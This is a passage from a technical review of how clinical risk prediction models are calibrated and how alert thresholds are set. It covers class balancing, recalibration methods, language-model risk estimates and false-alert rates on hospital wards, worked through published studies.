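The slope, b, should be 1. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, with high risks too high and low risks too low, which is typical of an overfitted model. A slope above 1 means they are not extreme enough. The intercept, a, should be 0, and researchers usually estimate it with b fixed at 1. A negative intercept then means the predictions are too high on average. In the example, the slope is about 1 and the intercept is about −1.1. Since e^(−1.1) is about 1/3, the real odds are about a third of the predicted odds at every level of predicted risk.

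Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between predicted and observed rates, weighted by the number of patients in each group:

ECE = Σ (nₖ/n) × |observed rateₖ − average predicted riskₖ|

Here the ECE is 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.14 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.067. ECE has two weaknesses. A model that gave all 1,000 patients a risk of 5% would have an ECE of zero but be useless for choosing whom to treat. The usual version also divides the 0 to 100% risk scale into ten equal bins, so when an event is rare, nearly every patient falls into the lowest bin, where overestimates and underestimates can cancel out.

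The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted risk, pᵢ, and the outcome, yᵢ, which is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not:

Brier = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

A lower Brier score is better, but it needs to be compared with a baseline. If the base rate is r, a forecast that gives every patient a risk of r has a Brier score of r(1 − r), which is 0.0475 at a base rate of 5%. The model in the table scores 0.0525, so it does worse than this constant forecast even though its AUROC is 0.83. Dividing every patient's predicted odds by three would lower the Brier score to 0.042. The AUROC would stay at 0.83 because the order of the patients would not change.

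### Brier scores for rare events

Kotula and colleagues predicted death or transfer to intensive care within 24 hours. They describe all their models that used notes as well calibrated because the Brier scores were 0.011 to 0.012, but the event was so rare that almost any low forecast would have produced similar scores.

The paper reports that 4.9% of patients had an event. The Brier score depends on a different base rate, the share of scored moments that were followed by an event. The paper does not give this rate, but it can be calculated from other figures. When the best model flagged the riskiest 5% of moments, its PPV was 12.53% and its sensitivity 52.15%. Out of 10,000 moments, it would flag 500, and about 63 of those flags would be correct. Those 63 are 52.15% of all the moments followed by an event, so there are about 120 such moments, a base rate of 1.2%. The paper's figures for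 flagging 10% and 15% of moments give the same base rate.

A constant forecast of 1.2%, the real risk, would have a Brier score of 0.012 × 0.988, or about 0.0119, which is within the range Kotula and colleagues report for models with 55 structured variables and thousands of concept codes. A constant forecast of 2.4%, double the real risk, would score 0.0120. The models may well be calibrated, but a Brier score rounded to three decimals can't show it. A calibration curve that showed risks below 20% in detail would be much more informative.

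The lower base rate also makes the ranking look better than it does in the paper. The structured-data model's area under the precision-recall curve is 0.199, about four times the 0.049 that the paper's plot marks for random guessing. On these moments, guessing would score about 0.012, so the model's area is about 17 times the level of guessing.

A model can also meet a fixed standard for the Brier score and still fail seriously. In *Unveiling the gap in heart failure*, Volpi e Silva, Nogueira-Pileggi and colleagues (2026) used Brazilian outpatient administrative records, without notes, to predict a first diagnosis of heart failure. They trained the model on about 10,000 people with heart failure and 10,000 without, and counted any Brier score below 0.15 as excellent. The model met that standard, scoring 0.136 on a validation group with about as many cases as non-cases, where a constant forecast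 of 50% would score 0.25.

They then tested the model on 8,716 people, of whom 175, or 2%, had heart failure. The AUROC was 0.84, but the Brier score was 0.189. The paper calls that score acceptable, though predicting a 2% risk for everyone would have scored 0.020, which is better. The reported accuracy and sensitivity imply that the model flagged about 3,040 people, of whom 144, or just under 5%, had heart failure. If it used the usual cutoff of 50%, it had predicted a risk of at least 50% for everyone it flagged.

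### Why balancing the classes distorts risk

The Brazilian model's predictions were far too high because half the people in its training data had heart failure. Developers often balance their training data this way when an event is rare, because a model can otherwise reach high accuracy by predicting that nobody will have it. Random undersampling discards patients without the event until the two groups are equal. Random oversampling duplicates the records of patients with the event. SMOTE, the synthetic minority oversampling technique, creates extra cases by interpolating between real ones.

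Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, measured the effect of class balancing on ten clinical datasets with structured inputs. They trained each model on the original data and on data balanced by each method, then tested it on patient data with the event at its natural rate. Balancing hardly changed the AUROC, with median falls of 0.002 for oversampling and 0.01 for SMOTE and no clear change for undersampling. The Brier score worsened by a median of 0.029 to 0.080, depending on the method.

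The clearest example of random oversampling damaging calibration is a logistic regression model for obstructive coronary artery disease, fitted to data from 4,407 people with chest pain, 11.1% of whom had the disease. The AUROC was 0.76 with or without oversampling, and the calibration slope stayed close to 1. But oversampling raised the Brier score from 0.089 to 0.201 and moved the calibration intercept from 0.05 to −2.08.

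You can predict that intercept from the class ratio. There were eight people without the disease for each person with it, so balancing the classes multiplies the odds by eight, which adds 2.08 to the log odds. A patient with a real risk of 5% would get a prediction of about 30%. More flexible models don't always follow this rule. For death in intensive care within 48 hours, the same calculation gives an intercept of −3.03. Undersampling produced −3.16, but oversampling produced only −0.91.

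One of the study's cardiology models was badly calibrated before anyone resampled its data. It predicted cardiovascular death in a group of people with prediabetes, about 3% of whom died this way. Its Brier score was 0.201 and its calibration intercept was −3.30. Predicting a 3% risk for everyone would have given a better Brier score, about 0.03. The original training had probably already balanced the classes, perhaps by giving deaths more weight, so checking that a developer did not resample is not enough to rule out this problem.

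Balancing increases sensitivity at a cutoff of 50%. But *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review of research on the method, describes work by van den Goorbergh and colleagues in which lowering the cutoff of a model trained without balancing improved the balance between sensitivity and specificity just as much. None of the 71 empirical studies in the review reported any measure of calibration, which helps to explain why the problem persists.

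Some evidence suggests that SMOTE does less harm than this. In *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, Liu (2026) tested it on five public datasets, most of them not medical, and found that it raised the average ECE only from 0.052 to 0.061, while undersampling raised it to 0.186. Liu concludes that SMOTE's gains in ranking typically outweigh the loss of calibration. However, at least 23% of the examples were positive in four of the five datasets, so they needed little balancing.

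The remaining dataset had only 1.4% positives, and undersampling it increased the ECE from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu attributes the increase mainly to the size of the training set, which shrank to about 50 examples, because a comparison model trained on an equally small sample did just as badly. But that sample was also balanced, so the comparison can't separate the effect of a small training set from that of a balanced one.

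### Synthetic cases in the stroke study

The Taiwanese stroke study suggests that SMOTE can do much more harm when a model is used at another hospital. Chen and colleagues trained models on structured data and text from Chia-Yi and tested them at Landseed. Each cell below gives the AUROC followed by the ECE.

| Model | No resampling | Undersampling | SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.816, 0.080 | 0.776, 0.176 | 0.692, 0.334 |
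| CatBoost | 0.832, 0.129 | 0.816, 0.253 | 0.776, 0.305 |
| LightGBM | 0.764, 0.225 | 0.769, 0.366 | 0.662, 0.409 |

With SMOTE, XGBoost's predictions were off by an average of 33 percentage points at a hospital where 7% of patients had AF. If nearly all the errors were overestimates, the average predicted risk was about 40%. The model also became much worse at ranking patients by risk. A test at the original hospital, Chia-Yi, would hardly have revealed this, because the AUROC there fell only from 0.858 to 0.845.

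AF was present in 32.6% of the training patients and 7% of the test patients, so even a model trained without resampling would tend to overestimate the risk of AF. XGBoost's ECE without resampling was 0.080, which is larger than the 7% AF rate in the test set.

A rough calculation separates the effect of balancing the classes from the effect of SMOTE's invented patients. Balancing a group in which 32.6% have AF only doubles the odds. If XGBoost's average prediction without resampling was 15% (the 7% base rate plus an error of 8 points), doubling the odds would raise it to about 27%, for an ECE of about 0.20. Undersampling produced a similar ECE of 0.176. SMOTE's was much higher, at 0.334, probably because the invented patients misrepresented what AF patients look like.

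Adding text had a mixed effect on calibration. For models trained at Landseed and tested at Chia-Yi, adding all the text lowered the ECE from 0.187 to 0.168 for XGBoost and from 0.161 to 0.133 for LightGBM, but raised it from 0.090 to 0.107 for CatBoost. According to the paper, text generally improved calibration, but CatBoost without text was the best-calibrated model in this comparison. These changes are small compared with the error from moving between hospitals with such different rates of recorded AF, and some of the difference in rates may come from the broad label.

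### Correcting the odds in Pre-AF 13

Shakhmatova and colleagues also trained the Moscow risk model Pre-AF 13 on balanced classes, randomly undersampling the training patients but keeping the natural class mix in the test set. Their performance measures do not include calibration. As examples, they give one patient with a predicted 24-month AF risk of 0.684 and another with 0.464. Neither number is a reliable estimate of the patient's actual risk, but a simple correction gives a more realistic one.

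By Bayes' rule, a patient's odds of AF are the base-rate odds multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more common the patient's features are among people who develop AF than among people who don't. Random undersampling removes patients without AF regardless of their features, so it leaves the likelihood ratio alone and changes only the base-rate odds. To undo it, divide by the base-rate odds in training and multiply by the real ones:

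corrected odds = predicted odds × (real base-rate odds ÷ training base-rate odds)

In balanced training data, the odds of developing AF are 1. About 10.6% of the patients in the study's 24-month table developed AF, so the real odds are 0.106/0.894, or 0.119.

For the first patient, the predicted odds are 0.684/0.316, or 2.16. Multiplying by 0.119 gives 0.257, or a risk of about 20%. For the other patient, the same correction lowers the odds from 0.866 to 0.103, or a risk of about 9%. The patient with a predicted risk of 68% therefore has about twice the average risk, and the patient with a predicted risk of 46% has a slightly below-average risk. The corrected risks also fit better with the study's paper score, Pre-AF 9, since no band of that score had an observed AF rate above about 36%.

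The correction assumes that the training classes were exactly equal in size, that no later step in the software had already adjusted the probabilities, and that the 10.6% rate applies to the doctor's patients. In a clinic where 5% develop AF, the same two predictions would correspond to risks of about 10% and 4%.

It is less safe to assume that the model was calibrated on balanced data. It performed much worse on test patients than on training patients, and a model that overfits this much usually makes predictions that are too extreme. The odds correction shifts every prediction by the same amount on the log-odds scale, so it doesn't correct the calibration slope. If the slope on new patients were 0.6 (an invented figure), the corrected risks would be about 16% and 10%. Measuring the actual slope requires outcomes from new patients.

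The formula is also unsuitable for SMOTE, because interpolation changes the features of the cases as well as their number. When Liu applied it to models trained with SMOTE, the average ECE rose from 0.090 to 0.096. Fitting a correction to real outcomes lowered the ECE to 0.026.

### Recalibration methods

Recalibration uses patients whose outcomes are known to fit a correction to the model's predictions. These patients must not come from the training set, because an overfitted model looks better there than it is. The event must also occur among them at its natural rate. Recalibration methods differ in how many features of the calibration curve they can change.

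The simplest method changes only the intercept, adding one number to every patient's log-odds so that the average prediction matches the event rate. In the 1,000-patient example, adding −1.1 corrects the whole model. This method needs the least data, but it still needs enough events to estimate the event rate. With 20 events, chance alone leaves that rate uncertain by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, and with 100 events by about 1.2. Changing the intercept fails when the slope is wrong, because it lowers the high and low predictions together when they should move towards each other.

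Platt scaling fits both an intercept and a slope:

corrected risk = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b × s))

Platt scaling fits a logistic curve to the model's raw score, commonly the log-odds. It can correct predictions that are both too high and too extreme. It needs patients with events across a range of predicted risks, since a slope fitted to patients with similar predictions is mostly noise. It also assumes that the error has a smooth S-shape, so it can't repair a model that is accurate for predicted risks up to 20% but far too high above that.

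Isotonic regression requires only that the corrected risk never falls as the predicted risk rises. Suppose three equal groups have predicted risks of 10%, 20% and 30% and observed rates of 6%, 12% and 10%. The method keeps 6% for the lowest group and merges the other two at 11%. A reliable fit usually takes hundreds of events. With few patients at the top of the range, the method can produce absurd results. For example, if the four highest-scoring patients all had the event, the next patient with a score that high would get a risk of 100%.

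Merging groups also creates ties, which can lower the AUROC. In Liu's tests on gradient boosting models trained with SMOTE, isotonic regression lowered the AUROC from 0.863 to 0.835. Part of the drop came from holding back 30% of the training data to fit the correction.

Temperature scaling, a common method for neural networks, divides the log-odds by a single number, T. With T = 2, a prediction of 90% becomes 75% and one of 10% becomes 25%. The method needs little data and suits a model that is overconfident in both directions. It does not suit a model that overestimates the risk of a rare event, because it moves every prediction towards 50% but never past it, so no value of T could bring the Moscow patient's 68% below 50%.

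Researchers disagree about how well these methods repair the damage from class balancing. In Liu's tests, Platt scaling reduced the average ECE of models trained with SMOTE from 0.061 to 0.021, and isotonic regression reduced it to 0.025, both lower than the 0.052 of models trained without resampling. But *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* describes simulations by Carriero and colleagues in which recalibration could not always repair the damage.

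Both results can be right. Each of these methods applies the same curve to all patients. If training on invented cases makes a model predict a 20% risk both for a patient whose real risk is 5% and for one whose real risk is 35%, no curve can separate them. Training on the original data avoids this problem, and Andersen and colleagues recommend it as the default when the predicted risks matter.

Recalibration can't correct a bad label. If a hospital recalibrates a model using principal discharge codes, the model will give a calibrated probability that a patient receives a code, rather than that the patient has worsening heart failure or arrhythmia.

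### Different hospitals and groups of patients

A model trained without resampling can still need recalibration in a new hospital. *Risk prediction in patients with heart failure with preserved ejection fraction* (Reitsma, Savarese and colleagues, 2026) describes the LIFE-Preserved model, which was developed on 20,332 patients in a Swedish registry. The model uses structured data such as age, kidney function and previous admissions to predict a first heart failure hospitalisation or cardiovascular death, over periods from a year to a lifetime. Reitsma, Savarese and colleagues tested it on two clinical trials and three collections of routine data, with 28,062 patients in total.

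Predictions matched the observed rates in three of the five groups. They were too high in the EMPEROR-Preserved trial, with an expected-to-observed ratio of 1.55 for women and 1.31 for men, and in routine data from NHS England, where the ratios were 1.24 for women and 1.28 for men. The correction multiplied the predictions by a single constant. With a ratio of 1.55, for example, a predicted risk of 31% becomes 20%.

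After this correction the predictions agreed with the outcomes in all five groups. Part of that agreement is automatic, because a constant calculated from a group's own outcomes will always fix that group's average. The more useful finding is that the predictions then also matched across the range of risk, which one constant does not guarantee. (Multiplying works less well for a model that predicts too little, since doubling a risk of 60% gives 120%. Changing the intercept on the log-odds scale avoids this.)

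The English result shows that the local event rate alone is not enough to predict whether a model will forecast too many events or too few. The Swedish model predicted too many events for the English patients, even though events were more frequent there than in Sweden, at 241 per 1,000 person-years against 169 for Swedish women and 148 for Swedish men. All the English patients had been in hospital with heart failure before, and their levels of NT-proBNP, a blood marker of strain on the heart, were much higher. The model evidently overestimated how much these differences raised the risk.

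Reitsma and colleagues still recommend the uncorrected Swedish version for everyday use because they consider the Swedish registry the most representative of ordinary practice. Based on their own results, however, the corrected version seems the better choice for an English hospital with similar patients. They advise recalibrating if broader registries become available, and suggest that the COVID-19 period and differences in patient selection may explain some of the errors.

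A model can also be well calibrated on average while overestimating risk in one group and underestimating it in another. If men had a risk of 8% and women 2%, in equal numbers, a model that gave everyone 5% would match the overall average, but its predictions would be too low for every man and too high for every woman. In the EMPEROR-Preserved trial, dividing every predicted risk by 1.43 would leave women's predictions about 8% too high and men's about 8% too low, in relative terms.

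Comparing AUROCs between groups does not test whether predicted probabilities are equally accurate in each group. Kotula and colleagues compared ranking performance by sex, race, ethnicity and age, and concluded that their models could make fair predictions. The Brier scores they describe are for the whole test group rather than for each subgroup. In Khurshid and colleagues' AF study, two groups had equal AUROCs, but the predicted probabilities were less accurate in one of them.

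Calibration can be corrected separately for each group, but the number of events in each group soon becomes too small. A hospital with 40 events a year has about 20 in women and 20 in men if they divide evenly. Each rate is then uncertain by a factor of about 1.5, roughly as large as the biggest error in the LIFE-Preserved tests. A small hospital may do better to use a correction from similar hospitals and check it against its own patients. Some groups are too small even in large datasets. Only 62 of the 4,642 patients in the US veterans' data that Reitsma and colleagues used were women.

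### Probabilities from language models

A hospital can get a risk estimate from a language model by asking for a number or by reading the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers, but neither estimate is calibrated by default.

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models and Artificial Neural Networks for Assessing 1-Year Mortality*, gave the discharge records of 2,758 heart attack patients from a Boston hospital to two small open models, Qwen-2 with 7 billion parameters and Llama-3 with 8 billion. They prompted each model for the patient's risk of dying within a year, on a scale from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Of these patients, 475 (17.2%) died. The C-index, which measures how well a model ranks patients by risk, was 0.65 for Qwen-2 and 0.56 for Llama-3.

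The paper gives no calibration figures for the language models in its main text, but its other results show that Qwen-2's high answers were far too high. Qwen-2's best cutoff was 0.55, so every patient above it had received an answer of at least 0.6, but only 29% of them died. Llama-3's best cutoff was 0.45, and 36% of the patients with answers of 0.5 or more died. Llama-3 gave answers below 0.5 to 89% of the patients who died.

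Risk estimates in steps of 0.1 would be too coarse for many uses, even from a good model. A ward patient with a 1% risk of deteriorating in the next day and another with a 4% risk would both get an estimate of 0, although the second is four times as likely to deteriorate.

Shi and colleagues compared the language models with SWEDEHEART-AI, a neural network that Swedish researchers had trained on structured data. SWEDEHEART-AI ranked patients better, with a C-index of 0.72, but it was also poorly calibrated. Its observed-to-expected ratio was 0.478, which means it predicted about twice as many deaths as occurred.

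Missing data is a more likely reason that the network predicted too many deaths in Boston than the paper's explanation, which is that mortality was higher there (17.2%) than in the Swedish data (9.6%). Higher mortality would normally make a model predict too few deaths. Only 21% of the Boston patients had a record of coronary angiography, an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries, compared with 80% in the Swedish training data. The gap was almost the same for records of a standard group of anti-clotting drugs. The network may have treated many patients as if they had not received care that they had. Shi and colleagues also call class balancing essential for training such models, which goes against most of the evidence on calibration.

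Reading the probabilities a model assigns to its possible answers gives a finer scale than the answer alone, but the predicted risks can still be too high or too low overall. In Zhan and colleagues' study of cancer patients, a newer Qwen model predicted far too many deaths but still ranked the patients well. Recalibration can correct this kind of error, but it can't improve a poor ranking.

Recalibrating Qwen-2's answers for patients who had heart attacks would achieve much less. With the best cutoff, 0.6, the correction would replace every answer at or above the cutoff with 29% and every lower answer with 13%. Those risks would be calibrated for that hospital, but they would barely separate higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones. Both language models that Shi and colleagues used date from 2024 and are far smaller than the frontier models of late 2026, so newer models may rank patients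 much better.

A correction applies only to the model version and prompt used to fit it. In the cancer study, rewording the question changed both the predictions and the ranking. A hospital that edits its prompt or switches to a newer model would therefore have to collect predictions and outcomes again and refit the correction, even if its patients and their notes had not changed.

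## Choosing an alert threshold and counting false alerts

A hospital has to choose the risk at which the model sends an alert, because even a well-calibrated risk of 12% is not enough to decide whether a nurse should see the patient. The threshold determines how many events the model catches and how many false alerts staff have to answer.

### How the base rate limits PPV

PPV depends on three numbers. If r is the base rate, true alerts make up a share sensitivity × r of all predictions, and false alerts make up (1 − specificity) × (1 − r). Dividing true alerts by all alerts gives:

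PPV = (sensitivity × r) / (sensitivity × r + (1 − specificity) × (1 − r))

The model in the first 1,000-patient example had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% at a base rate of 5%. Its PPV was 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.095), or about 30%.

The formula is easier to use in terms of odds:

odds that an alert is true = base-rate odds × sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio of an alert, here 0.8/0.1, or 8. An alert from this model multiplies the odds of the event by 8, but at a base rate of 1.2%, the PPV is still only 9%. With the same base rate and sensitivity, the specificity would have to be 99% for half the alerts to be true.

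### When an alert is worth sending

Let B be the benefit of a true alert and C the cost of a false one. For a patient with risk p, an alert brings the benefit with probability p and the cost with probability 1 − p. It is worth sending if pB is greater than (1 − p)C, which puts the threshold at:

threshold = C / (B + C)

If a true alert does nine times as much good as a false one does harm, the threshold is 1/10, or 10%.

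Few doctors could put numbers on B and C directly. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, use the easier question of how many biopsies a doctor would do to find one dangerous cancer. A doctor who would do no more than ten has a threshold of 10%. On a ward, the question would be how many patients a nurse should examine to find one who is about to get worse.

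The threshold also depends on what staff can do about the event. In another example from Vickers and colleagues, a drug lowers the risk of a heart attack by a tenth but gives 1% of patients an equally serious side effect. Its benefit equals its harm at a heart attack risk of 10%, where it prevents one heart attack per 100 patients. If it lowered the risk by a fifth, benefit and harm would be equal at a risk of 5%.

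Net benefit puts true and false alerts on one scale:

net benefit = true alerts/N − (false alerts/N) × threshold/(1 − threshold)

Here N is the number of patients. In the 1,000-patient example, the model sent 40 true and 95 false alerts. At a threshold of 10%, each false alert cancels a ninth of a true one, so the net benefit is 0.040 − 0.095/9, or 0.029. This equals the net benefit of 29 true alerts per 1,000 patients with no false ones. Sending no alerts has a net benefit of zero, and sending one for every patient has a net benefit of −0.056. If staff thought an alert worthwhile only above a 30% risk, the same 135 alerts would have a net benefit of about zero, because their PPV is also about 30%.

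### Why the threshold needs calibrated risks

A risk threshold only makes sense if the model is calibrated. The model in the calibration example overestimated risk, giving 23% to 200 patients when 9% had the event, and 50% to another 100 when 25% did. At a threshold of 20%, it would alert for all 300 patients, with 43 true alerts and 257 false ones. The net benefit would be −0.021, so the hospital would do better with no model. After recalibration, only the 100 higher-risk patients would pass the threshold, and the net benefit would rise to +0.006.

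Van Calster and Vickers, in *Calibration of risk prediction models*, simulated patients and found that miscalibration always lowered net benefit. It made a model worse than using none when the model overestimated risk and the threshold was above the event rate, or when it underestimated risk and the threshold was below the event rate. Hospital alerts usually have thresholds above the event rate because the events are rare, so overestimating risk is the greater danger. The paper cites a version of the Framingham heart risk score that overestimated risk in British general practice and did more harm than good at thresholds of about 20% and higher.

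Some hospital scores can be mistaken for probabilities. In *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*, Churpek, Carey and colleagues (2025) used structured data with balanced classes to train a deterioration model for general wards, then rescaled its output to 0–100. Only 9.0% of scores of 93 or more were followed by death or transfer to intensive care within 24 hours. A hospital can still set a threshold on such a score if it measures how often the event follows scores at that level. If it uses a single threshold, accuracy matters most for risks close to that threshold.

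### Alerts on a 30-bed ward

Kotula and colleagues report what happens when their ward model flags the riskiest 5%, 10% or 15% of scored moments. The outcome is again death or transfer to intensive care within 24 hours, and the inputs are structured data and concept codes from notes. These are the results per 1,000 scored moments, for the model that did best at the 5% cutoff:

| Share flagged | True alerts | False alerts | Sensitivity |
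|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.3 | 43.7 | 52% |
| 10% | 7.7 | 92.3 | 64% |
| 15% | 8.5 | 141.5 | 71% |

At the 5% cutoff, the model sends 50 alerts, of which about six are true and 44 are false. It misses nearly half of the moments that precede an event.

Lowering the alert threshold to flag 10% of moments instead of 5% adds 50 alerts but catches only 1.4 more of the moments that precede an event, so the added alerts have a PPV of about 3%. The overall PPV is still 7.7% because it includes the easier cases, which have the highest predicted risk. A hospital that considers an alert worthwhile only when the risk of an event is at least 5% should therefore stop well before flagging 10% of moments, even though the alerts as a whole would still have a positive net benefit.

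Suppose a 30-bed ward scores each patient every four hours. It would produce 180 scores and nine alerts a day, and about one of those alerts would be true.

The one true alert a day is often a repeat for the same patient. The model can score a patient six times in the 24 hours before an event, and it flags about half of those scores. At a base rate of 1.2%, one patient on the ward would deteriorate roughly every three days, after about three true alerts on average. Staff would receive about 25 alerts for each patient who deteriorates. False alerts also repeat. For example, a patient on dialysis who scores high at 08:00 will probably score high again at noon.

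More frequent scoring increases the number of false alerts. In live use, the model that Churpek and colleagues developed produced a median of 74 scores per stay, and the median stay was 65 hours. At that rate, a 30-bed ward would have about 800 scores a day. If 5% of them triggered an alert, the ward would receive about 40 alerts a day.

Counting by patient gives a more favourable picture. Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024), in *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*, compared six scores on 362,926 hospital stays in the Yale New Haven system, all based on structured data. At its moderate threshold, eCARTv5 flagged 52% of the moments that preceded an event, but it flagged 84% of the patients who deteriorated at least once beforehand. It also flagged 20% of all patients at some point, and 19% of those deteriorated. Any alert before the event counted, however early,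 so some of these catches came days ahead and may have had little to do with what went wrong. (Edelson works for the company that sells eCART and owns a stake in it.)

Staff may not have time to answer every alert, so the net benefit in practice may be lower than in theory. In *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, Singh, Shah and Vickers give a method for calculating the net benefit that a hospital can achieve with limited resources. If a nurse on the example ward can answer only four of the nine daily alerts and takes them in the order they arrive, more than half of the true alerts will go unanswered on average. The nurse would miss fewer true alerts by answering those with the highest predicted risk first.

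### An intensive care model with radiology reports

*Multimodal Deep Learning for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration in the ICU* (Sadanandan, March 2026) describes a model that combines vital signs, laboratory results and radiology reports. It predicts whether an intensive care patient will die, start a drug to raise blood pressure or start mechanical ventilation within 24 hours. The model uses no other clinical notes, and a third of the stays had no radiology reports.

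At the chosen threshold, sensitivity was 26.6% and PPV was 25.1%, and 2.8% of the hourly predictions preceded an event. Per 1,000 predictions, the model gives about 30 alerts, of which seven or eight are true, and misses 21 of the 28 moments that precede an event. A 20-bed unit with hourly predictions would get about 14 alerts a day, three or four of them true.

The intensive care model's PPV is twice the ward model's because the base rate is higher in intensive care. Its alerts are no more informative, since the likelihood ratio of an alert is about 12 for both models. At the ward's base rate of 1.2%, the intensive care model's PPV would be about 12%, and it would still catch only half as large a share of the moments before an event as the ward model.

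Adding the reports raised the AUROC from 0.760 to 0.786 and the precision-recall area from 0.137 to 0.191. That is a larger gain than Kotula and colleagues found, but there are reasons for caution. The reports alone ranked patients barely better than chance (AUROC 0.527). Sadanandan writes that each prediction used the latest report available at the time, but also that all hourly predictions in a stay shared one embedding. If the second statement is correct, early predictions may have drawn on later reports. The stated rules also allow at most 43 predictions per stay, but the totals work out to 76 per stay.

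Sadanandan chose the cutoff, 0.47, that gave the highest F1 on a separate set of patients. One more alert raises F1 only if its chance of being true is more than half the current F1. With an F1 of 0.26, the best cutoff falls where the real risk is about 13%. Using that cutoff implies that one true alert is worth about seven false ones. That ratio may be reasonable, but it comes from the F1 formula, not from a judgement about patients.

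A score at the 0.47 cutoff also does not mean a 47% risk. The uncorrected probabilities had an expected calibration error of 0.213, which temperature scaling reduced to 0.024. By the usual formula, that correction turns 0.47 into 39%, but only 25% of the moments above the cutoff preceded an event. The average error looks small because about 97% of the predictions lie below the cutoff, where no alert is sent. Sadanandan also acknowledges that the correction was fitted and tested on the same data.

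### Heart failure at home and AF from heart tracings

Two models that do not use notes predict events closer to this topic, and their papers count false alerts over time.

*AI-based prediction of worsening heart failure from low-resolution telemonitoring data* (Aerts, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes TRACER, which checks heart rate and blood pressure for signs of an upcoming heart failure admission. The data came from 276 Swedish patients who took daily measurements at home for six months. TRACER had a sensitivity of 67% and sent about 2.5 false alerts per patient per month, so a clinic with 200 patients would receive about 500 false alerts a month. The paper reports that staff would need about 21 evaluations to identify one true hospitalization.

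The figure of 21 evaluations per true alert is almost certainly too low. Only three of the hospitalized patients in the validation set had enough data to test, and TRACER detected two of them. TRACER separately assessed three measurements over overlapping two-week periods, so one admission could produce many true alerts. The published rates are consistent with about 374 alerts in total, of which 18 were true, and all 18 came from those two patients. That is nearly 190 alerts per hospitalized patient detected, although a nurse could deal with several in one phone call. When Aerts and colleagues repeated the test with five random splits of the patients, the average rose to 101 evaluations per true alert.

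They point out that a nurse currently reviews every measurement, so even a model with many false alerts could save work. It would do so only if nurses could safely skip patients without alerts. A test in which the model missed one of three hospitalized patients gives little evidence that they could.

*AF-Mamba* (Lee and Chon, 2026) uses the intervals between heartbeats to predict AF an hour before it starts. Its results show how much the choice of threshold matters. The last column below is calculated for a patient who has one AF episode a week.

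| Threshold chosen for | Sensitivity | PPV in the study | False alerts per day | PPV at one episode a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few false alerts | 77% | 96% | 0.15 | 43% |
| High sensitivity | 89% | 76% | 1.37 | 8% |

The published PPVs are high because 256 of the 1,582 one-hour recordings (16%) came from the period before an AF episode. Over a week of real monitoring, the stricter threshold would produce about one false alert for every 0.77 true ones. The looser threshold would catch slightly more episodes but produce nearly ten false alerts. The stricter threshold looks much better for a condition where a missed hour rarely matters.

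Even the figures in the last column may be too favorable. Lee and Chon measured false alerts in people with a normal rhythm, whose recordings came from different databases than those of the AF patients. People prone to AF may set off more false alerts on days without an episode. When Lee and Chon tested the model on databases not used to train it, sensitivity ranged from 25% to 94%, and specificity ranged from 61% (about nine false alerts a day) to 100%.

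The model's score was also already high, at about 0.70, eight hours before AF began, and rose only to about 0.80. The model seems to detect hearts prone to AF but to be much less able to predict the hour when AF will begin.

### Ways to send fewer alerts

Raising the threshold is the simplest way to reduce false alerts, but it causes the model to miss more events and to catch others later. Using tiers softens this trade-off. A moderate risk can change the colour of a patient's name on a screen, while a high risk sends a message to a nurse. Edelson and colleagues' results for eCARTv5 show what each tier gains and loses:

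| | Moderate threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| PPV per score | 17% | 23% |
| Patients flagged at least once | 20% | 13% |
| Deteriorating patients flagged | 84% | 76% |
| Median warning | 22 hours | 11 hours |

The high threshold cuts the number of flagged patients by more than a third, but it misses another 8% of those who deteriorate. It also halves the median warning time, though some of this loss reflects the extra misses, because a missed event counts as zero hours of warning. In the wider group of hospitals that Churpek and colleagues studied, the warning fell from 16 hours to five. Edelson and colleagues cite evidence that moving a deteriorating patient to intensive care within four to six hours may improve outcomes. A five-hour warning can therefore be enough if staff act on it at once, but not if they leave it until the next morning's round.

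Notes may be most useful as a second check on borderline scores. Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025), in *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, added this check to COMPOSER, a sepsis model for emergency departments that uses structured data. The system still sends an alert directly for scores of 0.75 or more. For scores between 0.5 and 0.75, a language model searches the notes for signs of sepsis and of illnesses that resemble it. The system then sends an alert only if sepsis is among the five most likely explanations and the notes suggest a bacterial infection.

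On past patients, the PPV rose from 22.6% to 52.9%, while sensitivity fell only from 72.9% to 72.1%. False alerts in a 20-bed unit would drop from about 18 a day to four. Results in live use were similar. This is the best evidence here that notes can reduce false alerts, but part of the gain may come from notes in which doctors had already written that they suspected an infection. For heart failure, the same step could check the notes of patients with borderline risks for mentions of extra pillows or missed diuretics, though it would need its own test.

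The results in a later conference abstract are less clear. *Integrating a Large Language Model Into Sepsis Predictive Tool Improves Clinical Acceptance* (2026) compares the periods before and after two emergency departments adopted the new version. Clinicians dismissed a smaller share of alerts as "no infection suspected", and the time to antibiotics did not change significantly. But there were 2,539 alerts in the 20 months before the change and 1,978 in the eight months after, a rise from about 127 a month to 247. The total should have fallen if the new version produced fewer false alerts. The departments may have been busier or counted alerts differently, but the abstract does not explain the rise.

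A model can also withhold predictions when a patient's data look unlike its training data. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* describes one such model, the original COMPOSER. In intensive care at an outside hospital, it sent 85% fewer false alerts per patient-hour than a simpler neural network, with almost the same PPV (24.3% compared with 23.0%). If both measures count the same alerts, true alerts must have fallen nearly as much as false ones. Patients with unusual data, who may be among the sickest, also get no warning.

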